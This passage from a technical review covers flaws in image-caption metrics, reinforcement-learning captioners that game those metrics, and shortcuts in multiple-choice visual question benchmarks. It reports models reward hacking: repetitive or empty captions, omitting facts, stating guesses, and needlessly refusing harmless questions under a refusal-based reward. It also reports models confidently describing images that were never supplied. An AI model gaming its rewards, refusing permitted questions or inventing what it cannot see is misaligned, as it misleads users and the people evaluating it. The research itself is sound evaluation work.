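CHAIR does not use CLIP, but it checks only which objects a caption names, which CLIP judges fairly well. CHAIR would miss a wrong count, a wrong colour or two people with their roles reversed. Human raters can notice such errors. People compared captions of 300 images and preferred ViMaR's to those from VisVM in 64.0% of cases, to those from CLIP search in 65.3% and to those from greedy decoding in 69.7%. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred ViMaR's captions to the best-of-30 captions in 65.4% of cases, even though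 it had picked the best-of-30 captions itself and any bias towards its own preferences should have favoured them. None of these comparisons shows whether the gain came from fewer errors or richer detail.

### The trade-off between CLIPScore and CIDEr

Captions that CLIPScore rates highly are often specific, while CIDEr favours what people typically write. Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, measured how a captioner moves from one to the other. Their model scores each possible next word twice, once with the image ($f_{\text{image}}$) and once without it ($f_{\text{none}}$), and then exaggerates the difference:

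$$f_{\text{none}} + \gamma\,(f_{\text{image}} - f_{\text{none}}).$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary captions, and larger values favour words that distinguish the image from others. The method moves captions toward higher CLIPScores, although it doesn't use CLIP or select among finished captions. The last column gives the share of captions that CLIP rated closer to their own image than to any other test image.

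| $\gamma$ | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Own image closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126.1 | 0.775 | 26.5% |
| 1.5 | 113.2 | 0.796 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 78.6 | 0.808 | 44.6% |
| 3 | 41.7 | 0.808 | 49.4% |
| 4 | 17.3 | 0.782 | 44.7% |

CIDEr fell by more than a third between $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, but this exaggerated the harm, because people hardly noticed a loss. In a survey that asked which caption was better and which was more descriptive, people rated the ordinary caption better in 50.5% of comparisons and the guided one in 46.6%, but they found the guided captions more descriptive by 52.7% to 45.8%. Separate surveys on each question showed no clear difference.

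CLIPScore did not change when $\gamma$ rose from 2 to 3, although the captions now contained repetitions and invented words such as "dingroomy". A system that used CLIPScore to choose between captions from the two settings would, on average, not favor the readable ones.

More specific captions also risk more errors. On photographs of dogs, the share of captions that named a breed rose from 1.9% to 42.4% at $\gamma = 2$, and 58.5% of those breed names were correct. So captions with a correct breed rose from about 1% to 25% of the total, and captions with a wrong one rose from under 1% to about 18%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a reader considers a wrong breed than just "dog".

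### Which blind spots have shrunk

Ahmadi and Agrawal's figures cover metrics published between 2021 and 2023. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) compares CLIPScore with newer scorers on similar errors. VQAScore gives a large VQA model the image, asks whether the image shows what the caption describes, and uses the probability the model gives to "yes" as the score. The paper's own metric, also called BEiTScore, is a smaller model that processes image and caption together, trained partly on captions into which a language model had inserted errors. The table shows how often each scorer scored the true caption higher than a false one.

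| Error in the false caption | CLIPScore | VQAScore | GPT-4o | BEiTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does what to whom | 59.8% | 82.3% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| Spatial relation | 60.6% | 82.2% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| Two objects exchanged | 61.2% | 82.9% | 78.4% | 88.6% |
| Number of objects | 64.2% | 83.1% | 55.7% | 85.7% |
| Text visible in the image | 81.7% | 93.3% | 62.3% | 89.8% |
| Error late in a long caption | 0.0% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 90.7% |

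(CLIPScore gets 0% in the last row because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens, or word pieces, so both captions receive the same score.)

Scorers that process image and text together are clearly better at judging roles, spatial relations and long captions. VQAScore and BEiTScore also handle counts much better. BEiTScore's training included the same kinds of error as these tests, so its results may not extend to other kinds. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did poorly on counts and visible text, but current VLM judges may do better.

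Word order remains difficult for image-text models. Winoground tests this with pairs of captions that contain the same words in different orders, each fitting a different image. VQAScore chose the right caption for both images in 60.8% of cases, BEiTScore in 55.5% and CLIPScore in 35.5%, compared with 89.5% for people and 25% for chance.

Metrics are usually tested by how well they agree with human ratings, but this agreement reflects little of this progress. VQAScore correlated less well than CLIPScore with Flickr8k's expert ratings (41.0 against 52.3), although it detected every kind of error in the table more often. When Gomes and colleagues trained a smaller version of BEiTScore without the false captions, its correlation fell only from 59.4 to 57.6, but its accuracy on exchanged objects fell from 80.0% to 69.4%.

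The older metrics still have their faults. Charles, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics*, found that CLIPScore rated captions with left and right reversed slightly higher than correct ones. Shuffling a caption's words lowered its CLIPScore by 10% and its PAC-S by only 3%.

CLIP-type models also still handle negation poorly. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, note that CLIP often matches "no dog" with pictures of dogs, and *HANCLIP* (2026) reports that many recent models of this type perform near chance on a negation benchmark. CLIP may encode negation without using it. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a direction in CLIP's vector space that corresponds to negation, and shifting vectors along it improved how the model handled negated texts, without retraining.

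Other metrics besides CLIP also favor prominent objects. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested CLIPScore, PAC-S, UMIC, the VLM-based metric FLEUR and a language-model judge. All five gave their highest scores when the object in the caption filled 50% to 70% of the measured area. Turning the image upside down or moving the object changed scores by 6% to 9%, although people almost always considered both versions equally well described. Such a change would not affect which caption is chosen if it shifted the scores of all an image's captions equally. But when two captioning systems' average scores differed by 0.7%, harmless edits reversed their order in up to about 37% of cases.

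Another problem is that some newer scorers give many candidates the same score. *DEPICT* (2026) found that DSG, a metric based on a VLM's answers to questions derived from the text, gave the maximum score to between 31% and 41% of the image-text pairs tested. If several captions in a pool reach the maximum, the choice among them depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

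## What training on a scorer reveals that validation misses

Researchers validate a captioning metric by checking how well its scores agree with human ratings on a fixed collection of captions. A metric can do well on this test and still overlook serious errors, because the collection may contain no captions with those errors. Training a captioner to raise its score on the metric produces such captions, often in large numbers.

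### Agreement with human ratings

Each item in a validation set consists of an image, a caption and a human rating. In one item from the Nebula dataset, which *Rigel* (2026) reproduces, the caption is "a man riding a dirt bike on top of a grass covered field" and the rating is 1.00, the maximum. Two existing metrics scored it 0.58 and 0.59. That is no fault in itself, since a metric may use its scale differently from people as long as it puts captions in the same order. The usual measure of agreement is therefore a rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$. In its simplest form,

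$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of captions that the metric and people put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Papers usually multiply the result by 100 and use variants that handle ties differently. Without ties, a value of 50 means agreement on 75% of pairs.

A metric's validation result depends heavily on the collection of human ratings. In *EXPERT* (2025), BLEU-4 scores 16.9 on one collection and 46.3 on another. The result also depends on which pairs of captions count. Chen and colleagues put all the captions into one list, whatever image they describe, as the CLIPScore study did before them. With three captions for each of 200 images, the list has 179,700 pairs, but only the 600 that compare two captions of the same image matter for choosing a caption from a pool.

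The captions in the collections used to validate a metric usually come from people and from captioners that nobody had tuned to that metric. Two metrics that give the same score to every caption in a collection will have identical correlations with the human ratings, even if one gives a low score to "a dog with a ball with a ball", which is not in the collection, and the other gives it a high score. Gomes and colleagues add that most collections contain short captions and mainly test whether a caption fits the picture as a whole.

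A high correlation can therefore lead people to trust a metric too much. *VELA* (2025) presents a metric for long captions that matched a dataset's fluency ratings much better than individual people did, and suggests that the metric could replace human judges of grammar and naturalness. But the people's correlation with those ratings was only 28.1 on one test set and 23.4 on the other, perhaps because most of the captions were fluent, leaving few differences to rank. Such a test cannot show how the metric would score a caption full of repetitions.

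### Ranking captions and ranking systems

In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) tested metrics on the long captions that recent VLMs write. They first asked people to rate each caption from 1 to 5, but the ratings were too inconsistent, so they switched to asking which of two captions was better. Graduate students made 6,522 such comparisons among captions written by 14 VLMs and by people, spending more than two minutes on each.

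The study measured agreement in two ways. It counted how often a metric's verdict on a single pair matched a person's, with ties allowed. It also ranked the captioning systems by the human verdicts and by the metric's, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, given here on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Scorer | Agreement on single pairs | Correlation of system rankings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 0.930 |
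| Caption length (longer wins) | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 0.890 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.279 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.574 |

(VDC-Score turns a human caption into questions and answers, and has a language model check the candidate against them. Two people agreed with each other on 68.3% of pairs.)

VDC-Score was worse than caption length at judging single pairs of captions but much better at ranking systems. Random mistakes on single pairs average out over hundreds of comparisons, but mistakes that always favour the same systems do not. Cheng and colleagues compared the win rate each metric gave a system with the win rate people gave it. The average difference was 8.2 percentage points for METEOR and 4.4 for GPT-4o.

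A system that selects among candidates can also exploit a scorer's consistent preference for one trait. On single pairs, picking the longer caption worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4o, but it would stop working once a captioner began to pad its output.

CLIPScore ranked the systems in nearly the reverse of the human order. Its 77-token limit cannot fully explain this, because a variant built for longer text also had a negative correlation (−0.226). GPT-4o's result as a scorer also needs some caution, because GPT-4o was one of the captioners compared. People ranked it near the top, so a bias towards its own captions is unlikely to have lowered the correlation.

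### Training as repeated selection

Reinforcement learning turns a scorer into a training signal, called a reward. The captioner samples a caption $y$ for an image, and the scorer compares it with a baseline, such as the caption $y_g$ that the model produces by always taking the most probable word. Training then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\bigl(s(y) - s(y_g)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y).$$

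The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$ is the direction that increases the probability of caption $y$ fastest. The training step raises that probability if $y$ scores above the baseline and lowers it if $y$ scores below. Newer methods sample a group of captions and use the group's average score as the baseline.

Training is not bound by best-of-N's $N$-fold limit, because each round starts from the model that the previous round produced. Suppose that one in a million of a model's captions has a flaw the scorer rewards, and that each round doubles the odds of producing such a caption. After 10 rounds, about one caption in a thousand will have the flaw, and after 20 rounds about half will. Best-of-16 with the original model would return at most 16 flawed captions in a million. (Many methods add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which slows this growth.)

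### Captioners trained on reference-free metrics

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, used training of this kind to look for flaws in metrics. The title refers to a story about colonial Delhi, where officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The researchers trained a small captioner on COCO's human captions, then continued its training with one of five reference-free metrics as the reward. Of these metrics, BLIPScore is CLIPScore with a different image-text model, and the two versions of InfoMetIC also check for wrong words and for parts of the image that the caption leaves out.

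| Metric used as reward | Its own score, before and after | CIDEr after | METEOR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 110.5 | 27.4 |
| CLIPScore | 73.5 → 77.2 | 52.6 | 27.3 |
| BLIPScore | 45.1 → 47.0 | 68.4 | 26.9 |
| InfoMetIC | 40.3 → 46.3 | 47.5 | 26.9 |
| InfoMetIC+ | 10.9 → 15.2 | 38.2 | 26.9 |
| UMIC | 66.5 → 74.0 | 35.0 | 24.8 |

Every metric rose when it served as the reward, but nearly all the captions became repetitive or incoherent. Before the extra training, the captioner described one photograph as "a dog laying on a rug with a tennis ball". After training on CLIPScore, its caption ended "with a white ball on a rug with a white ball and white ball". Training on UMIC led to the lowest CIDEr score, although UMIC had detected shuffled words better than CLIPScore in Ahmadi and Agrawal's tests.

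METEOR scores hardly changed when CLIPScore was the reward, probably because repetition does not reduce coverage of the human captions. Anyone using METEOR as the only off-target metric would have missed the damage.

CIDEr can also fall because of harmless changes in wording, so Ma and colleagues had GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, grade captions of 5,000 test images. The differences they report imply that the five metric-trained models' captions scored 14 to 23 points lower, out of 100, than the original captioner's.

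### Repairing the metric with its own failures

Ma and colleagues then retrained CLIP on the bad captions. For each of 113,287 images, they used one human caption as a correct match and a caption from the metric-trained model as a wrong one. For comparison, they also fine-tuned CLIP on the human captions alone.

They tested both versions on Flickr8k's expert ratings and on Flaws Caption, a new benchmark of 5,000 images, each with five human captions and five flawed ones. A metric succeeds on an image if it scores a human caption highest, so random choice would succeed half the time.

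| Scorer | Correlation with experts | Success on Flaws Caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 53.5 | 55.2% |
| CLIPScore, ordinary fine-tuning | 57.4 | 56.3% |
| CLIPScore, retrained on bad captions | 56.3 | 96.6% |

Anyone who relied on the usual validation would choose the ordinary fine-tuned version, which does little better than chance when half the pool is flawed. UMIC and the first version of InfoMetIC did worse, succeeding in less than a third of cases, so they tended to score the flawed captions higher.

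The 96.6% partly reflects the test's design, because the flawed captions resemble those used in the retraining. Training a captioner on the repaired metric provides better evidence. GPT-4V rated that captioner's captions 5.7 points above the original captioner's, while it rated captions from training on the ordinary fine-tuned metric about 3 points below the original's. Ma and colleagues describe only one round of repair, so a longer search might still find new flaws.

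An earlier repair relied on guessing the flaws in advance. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, found that training on CLIPScore alone cut CIDEr from 110.3 to 11.2. One caption of an airport ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". They made ungrammatical captions by repeating, removing, inserting and reordering words in human ones, and trained a small network on top of CLIP's text vectors to estimate the probability $g(c)$ that a caption $c$ is grammatical. With

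$$R = 2 \times \text{CLIPScore} + g(c)$$

as the reward, CIDEr recovered to 71.0 and the repetition largely disappeared.

Their results also show that two metrics other than the training target can mislead. CLIP found the right image from the unreadable captions in 42.5% of cases, but from human captions in only 29.5%, so successful retrieval with a related model did not indicate readability. CIDEr underrated the repaired captions. People preferred them 51.0% to 30.8% over captions from a CIDEr-trained model, with the rest ties, although that model had a much higher CIDEr score of 124.9. This comparison used only 50 images.

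### Captions that leave things out

CHAIR, which counts mentions of objects that are not in the image, served as an independent check on captions selected with CLIP. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports that using CHAIR as a reward cut the share of the image's objects that captions mentioned from 71.3% to 20.6%, because the captioner avoided naming absent objects by naming few objects. A reward that also credited captions for mentioning objects in the image kept that share at 70.2%, and 93.2% of the objects mentioned were present.

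A single overall verdict from a judge model can have the same effect. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), using such verdicts as rewards quickly reduced false statements but made captions omit many more facts. Several recent methods therefore reward accuracy and coverage separately. *BalCapRL* (2026) breaks a caption into individual statements and scores the share that are correct, along with the share of a reference caption's statements that the caption covers. *CCCaption* (2026) also combines rewards for correctness and completeness.

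### Answering questions from the caption

Another approach avoids asking for an opinion about the caption. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, give the caption to a language model that cannot see the image and have it answer multiple-choice questions about the image. The reward is the share of correct answers,

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{answer to } q_k \text{ from caption } c \text{ is correct}\bigr],$$

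where $N$ is the number of questions drawn. The options appear in a new random order each time, because language models tend to favour certain positions. A VLM wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those that a second VLM answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. The captioner never sees the questions, so it cannot tailor a caption to them and has to describe whatever they might ask about.

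Xing and colleagues compared this reward with two judge models. One judge had been trained on many short captions written for image generation, and a captioner trained on its scores wrote shorter and shorter captions until it produced only ":description". The other judge gave higher scores to long captions, and training on its scores led the captioner to write long passages that had little to do with the image.

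Prism tests a captioner by having a text-only model answer benchmark questions from its captions. The average score was 39.9% before training, 38.4% and 42.5% after training with the two judges, and 48.3% after training with CapRL, which equals the score of a model with 24 times as many parameters. But Prism has nearly the same form as CapRL's reward, and the answering model was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. A more independent test used the captions to train new VLMs. Those trained with CapRL's captions averaged 59.9% over 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.1% for those trained with an earlier set of captions for the same images.

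The reward does not penalize a false detail if no question depends on it, and it can favor guessing even when a question does. Suppose a question has four options and the text-only model picks one at random when the caption gives no answer. Omitting the detail then gives an average reward of 0.25, while stating a guess that is right with probability $p$ gives an average of $p$. A captioner with a 30% chance of reading a player's number correctly therefore gets more reward on average for stating it, although the caption will be wrong 70% of the time.

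Length is a related problem, because a longer caption answers more questions. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video and adds a reward for brevity, which is highest for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. Without this reward, more than 30% of outputs became so long that the system cut them off.

Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with a reward that favours coverage over accuracy. For images, a coverage score rose by 14.4 points and a factuality score by only 1.2. For video, accuracy fell as coverage rose. On the Dream-1K benchmark, the share of reference content that captions covered rose from 33.4% to 45.4%, while the share of caption statements judged correct fell from 89.4% to 82.3%. On the object part of the CaReBench benchmark, coverage rose from 29.9% to 54.8% and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 70.6%. Yang and colleagues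 attribute the loss partly to true details that the reference captions lack. That explanation is less convincing for Dream-1K, where they had written denser references and relaxed the matching to allow for such details.

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares CapRL with the paper's own captioner, also called VCap. A text-only model answered questions about equally well from either system's captions (66.56% and 66.58%), but on a test of factuality CapRL scored 63.8 and VCap 86.4. The captioners may have started from different models, so CapRL's reward may not be the cause of its lower factuality. Still, the comparison shows that a question-answering score can miss a large difference in factuality.

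VCap's reward comes from a VLM that compares the caption with a reference caption and checks each discrepancy against the image. The VLM scores correctness and completeness separately. When Lu and colleagues removed the correctness score, factuality fell from 81.5 to 76.0, close to the untrained model's 76.3. When they removed the completeness score, coverage of reference facts fell from 58.8% to 55.3%, close to the untrained model's 55.6%.

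They also compared reinforcement learning with a single round of selection. For the single round, they drew eight captions per image from the original model, kept the one that VCap's reward rated highest and fine-tuned the model to imitate those choices. The model's average score on one group of caption tests fell from 77.9 to 77.7, while reinforcement learning with the same reward raised it to 81.5. So repeated selection can lead to both good and bad captions that a single round does not reach.

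VCap ranked first among five models in a human evaluation on 500 images, but its captions averaged about 1,500 words, while those of the other four averaged 350 to 500. Evaluators checked lists of possible omissions and false statements. A very long caption omits less, and the evaluation did not penalize captions for being tedious to read. VCap's reward agreed with the human ranking on 61.1% of pairs of captions. The paper compares this with a chance level of 50%, but the true chance level is higher because the paper counts ties as agreement.

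### Format, refusals and visual evidence

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in VQA in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, a VLM answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for using the right format. The reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy only 1.1-fold. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first depends on how low the format score started. Still, accuracy rose by only 0.17 units for each unit of reward, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for rewards that checked the answer.

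Most of the experiments involved questions that the model should either answer or refuse for safety reasons. The simplest reward looked only at this decision. On a risky question, refusing earned 3 points and answering cost 3. On a harmless question, answering earned 1.5 and refusing cost 1.5. If a question has probability $p$ of being risky, refusing has the higher expected reward when

$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p),$$

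which simplifies to $p > 1/3$. A model that maximises this reward will refuse many questions that are probably harmless.

A second reward also gave credit for words shared with a reference answer. A third added credit for mentioning things on a list of the image's contents and penalized words found neither on the list nor in the reference answer. The table shows how often a larger VLM classified the trained model's response as reward hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

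| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With reference answer and image keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models had fewer such failures, but size did not make up for a poor reward. With the decision-only reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses worse than those the model gave before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% when the reference answer was added. In several settings, failures were more common among responses whose reward had risen than among all responses.

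Adding image keywords made the results slightly worse at every size. A response can earn credit for keywords by naming objects in the picture without using them to answer the question. The differences are only 2 to 3 percentage points on a test of 320 questions, so any one could be chance, but all four go in the same direction.

Yao and colleagues report the opposite effect when they used a VLM instead of a keyword list to check whether a response fitted the image. The VLM verifier lowered the failure rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. But they tested the keyword verifier on safety questions and the VLM verifier on chart questions, so the task may explain some of the difference.

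Qwen3-VL-235B both verified the chart answers during training and graded the results afterwards. The grader was kept out of training only for the safety questions, although an appendix states that it took no part in training. Some of the improvement on charts could therefore come from responses that suit this model's particular judgements. Grading by people or by an unrelated model would better test whether the answers improved.

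## Picking the right option without the question or the image

In a multiple-choice VQA test, the benchmark's creators write the candidate answers. The model rates the options and returns one, and the evaluator checks only whether that option is the one marked correct. A correct choice therefore gets full marks even if the model ignored the image or the question. How much this inflates scores depends on the wrong options.

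A model can take three shortcuts to the right option. It can use the options alone, if right answers tend to look different from decoys. It can use the question and the options, if one option is the most likely whatever the picture shows, such as "yellow" for the colour of a banana. Or it can use the image and the options, if only one option names something in the picture. Researchers measure these shortcuts with blind baselines, which are systems tested without the image, the question or both. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the paper that introduced the VQA dataset already gave results for models that saw only the question.

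### What the options give away

Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, studied Visual7W, a dataset of four-option multiple-choice questions about photographs. They trained a small neural network to rate each option, and repeated the training with different parts of the problem withheld. People answered 1,000 of the questions under some of the same conditions.

| Information available | Network | People |
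|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | – |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 36.4% |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| Image, question and options | 65.7% | 88.4% |

The network reached 52.9% from the options alone, compared with 25% for guessing. The image and question together added only 12.8 points. People who saw the question but not the image did much worse than the network. They had not studied tens of thousands of earlier questions, so they could not know which answers tended to be right.

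Annotators wrote the decoys after seeing the question and the right answer but not the photograph. For "What animal is running?" they might offer "tiger", "lion" and "cat" as alternatives to "dog", and a photograph of a dog in a park rules out all three. A system could therefore often pick the right answer from the image and the options, without the question.

The options alone gave clues to the right answer because annotators did not reuse other questions' right answers as decoys often enough. The training set has 69,817 questions and 19,503 different right answers. If annotators had drawn all their decoys from these answers, each would have appeared as a decoy about 10.7 times on average. The actual average was 7.2. Many decoys were phrases that were rarely or never the right answer to any question.

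Chao and colleagues turned this imbalance into a rule that needs no neural network. If an answer $C$ was right $t$ times in the training set and served as a decoy $d$ times, its score is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid C) = \frac{t}{t + d/3},$$

where the 3 is the number of decoys per question. An answer that never appeared in training gets 0.5. An answer with the average counts, 3.6 and 7.2, gets 0.6, while a phrase that appeared only as a decoy gets 0. Picking the option with the highest score was right 48.7% of the time on the test questions.

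### Three rules for decoys

Chao and colleagues propose that decoys should be right answers elsewhere as often as the correct option is, and should be as plausible as it both to someone who sees only the question and to someone who sees only the image. A single decoy can rarely be that plausible to both. If the question is "What vehicle is pictured?" and the photograph shows a train, the only answer that suits both the question and the image is "a train", which is correct.

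They therefore combined two kinds of decoy: correct answers to similar questions about other images, which fit the question, and correct answers to different questions about the same image, which fit the image. They retrained the network on each set of decoys.

| Information available | Original decoys | From the same image | From similar questions | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | 27.0% | 34.1% | 17.7% |
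| Image and options | 62.4% | 27.3% | 55.0% | 23.6% |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 84.1% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| Image, question and options | 65.7% | 84.1% | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% |

Decoys from the same image removed the image shortcut but created a worse one through the question. A question about colour might now have "two", "a park" and "in the morning" as its wrong options, so the network reached 84.1% without the image and did no better with it. With both kinds of decoy, adding the image to the question and options raised accuracy by 14.2 points, compared with 7.5 points originally. The question shortcut remained, since the network still scored 37.8% without the image, far above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven options.

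The same method helped less on the VQA dataset. The options alone had given 31.2% accuracy there, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 options. With both kinds of new decoy, the image raised accuracy from 54.4% to 63.7%. Many VQA questions are answered "yes" or "no", and each is the only sensible decoy for the other.

Automatic selection can also let in decoys that are correct. Chao and colleagues discarded decoys too similar in meaning to the right answer, but their measure gave "lady" and "woman" a similarity of 0.632 and "cat" and "dog" 0.857. Both scores fell below the 0.9 cut-off, so the filter would keep such decoys. Ambiguous decoys were still not common enough to make the test unreliable, since people answered 84.1% of the revised Visual7W questions correctly with seven options, compared with 88.4% of the originals with four.

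### Answers that follow from the question

A blind baseline shows what a model can already answer without the image, but not what it could learn to answer from patterns in the benchmark. To measure the latter, Brown and colleagues divided each benchmark into five parts, trained a text-only model with 7 billion parameters on the questions, options and answers of four parts, and tested it on the fifth. They rotated the parts so that every question was tested. The table gives the average probability the model assigned to the right option.

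| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (multiple-choice questions) | 25.5% | 39.1% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% |

VSI-Bench has questions about the size, number and arrangement of objects in videos, and CV-Bench has similar ones about images. Their designers generated the questions from templates, which left patterns in the answers. When CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that mention one. An ordinary blind test would not have revealed the problem on VSI-Bench, because the untrained model did about as well there as on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require the image.

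By contrast, training on the text of MMMU, a set of university-level questions, taught the model almost nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. It probably relied on general knowledge, which rebalancing the options would not remove.

These patterns can make a model look as if it has learned to see better. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them. They then removed the 54% of test questions that were easiest to predict from answer statistics, and the trained model's advantage from seeing the videos grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the advantage at 12.4, which suggests that the increase wasn't a chance result of using a smaller test.

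### Answers that match the image

Newer benchmarks often screen out questions that a language model can answer without the image, but fewer check whether a model can answer without the question. In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) gave VLMs the image or video and the options but withheld the question. The models averaged 51.6% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 61.1% when they also saw the question. Choosing the option that CLIP rated most similar to the image gave 42.1%.

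CLIP did poorly when choosing between a VQA model's wrong answer and the right one, because both usually suited the picture. It did well here because many decoys named things that were not in the picture. Some of the models' success may be legitimate, though. If the options are four colours and the photograph shows one red car, a model can infer that the question asks for the car's colour, but it still has to look at the car to answer.

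The study's most striking claim is that about 80% or more of the questions are biased in this way. That figure counts a question as biased if any one of five models answers it correctly without the question. Five models guessing independently would meet this condition on

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

of five-option questions and $1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$ of four-option questions. MMStar has four options and its figure was 78.6%, so the count shows almost nothing there. On NExT-QA, a five-option benchmark about videos, it was 84.9%.

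The share of questions that all five models answered correctly is more informative. It was 27.2% on NExT-QA and 13.7% on MMStar, whereas five models guessing independently would all be right on 0.03% and 0.1% of questions. But models with similar training also guess alike. If all five always made the same guess, they would all be right on 20% of NExT-QA's five-option questions and 25% of MMStar's four-option ones. Only the NExT-QA result exceeds this limit.

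Average accuracy avoids the problem because it does not depend on whether the models choose the same answers. Without the question, the five models scored between 50.4% and 62.3% on NExT-QA, where random guessing gives 20%, and between 39.6% and 47.0% on MMStar, where it gives 25%. The bias appears on both benchmarks and is much larger on NExT-QA.

### GroundAttack

Zhang and colleagues developed GroundAttack to replace decoys that do not suit the image. A VLM first describes the image or video. A language model then uses the description, the question and the right answer to write 128 wrong answers. GroundAttack sorts these into four groups by meaning, so that the final decoys differ from one another, and takes from each group the answer that a CLIP-type model rates closest to the image. The table shows how one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did with the old and new decoys.

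| Decoys | NExT-QA | NExT-QA, no question | MMStar | MMStar, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| Machine-written, picked at random | 65.6% | – | 63.3% | – |
| GroundAttack | 50.4% | 25.6% | 51.8% | 33.1% |

Accuracy without the question fell to near chance on NExT-QA. On MMStar, it fell partly because GroundAttack gave every question four decoys instead of the original three.

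A better test would also make the question matter more, but the new decoys did this only slightly. Averaged over the five models, seeing the question raised accuracy on NExT-QA by 13.8 points with the original decoys and by 16.4 points with the new ones. On MMStar, the gain rose from 10.3 to 12.9 points. The new decoys mainly made the test harder whether or not the models saw the question.

Choosing decoys by similarity to the image could create a reverse shortcut, as decoys from the same image did in Visual7W. GroundAttack keeps the best match out of about 32 candidates in each group. If the right answer matched the image only as well as a typical candidate, it would be the worst match of the five options about 94% of the time, and a system could nearly solve the test by picking the option least similar to the image. Right answers usually match better than that, so the true figure is lower,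 but the study does not report how well this rule would do. The smallest model, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, scored 18.4% on NExT-QA without the question, slightly worse than guessing, which hints at the problem.

Some of the new decoys may also be correct answers. The language model that writes them works only from a description of the image, and the selection step favours answers that fit the image, as correct answers do. Zhang and colleagues inspected examples themselves but had no one else answer the revised questions, so nobody knows how much of the fall from 79.6% to 50.4% is due to ambiguous options. Revising questions by machine has caused problems in text benchmarks too. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote flawed questions. The share with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but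 an automatic checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions.

### Frontier models without the images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) tested four leading models of the time on six benchmarks with the images removed but the prompts still telling the models to answer from the image. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images, and they rarely objected that the images were missing. In a separate test with 200 questions about images that did not exist, every model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it was a Texas plate reading BYR 3342.

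The share of accuracy kept is not corrected for guessing. A model that scores 70% on a four-option test with the images and guesses at random without them would still keep 36% of its accuracy. The table uses the accuracies and counts of correct answers that Asadi and colleagues give for three benchmarks. The last column subtracts the guessing rate (25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two) from both scores before calculating the share.

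| Model and benchmark | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
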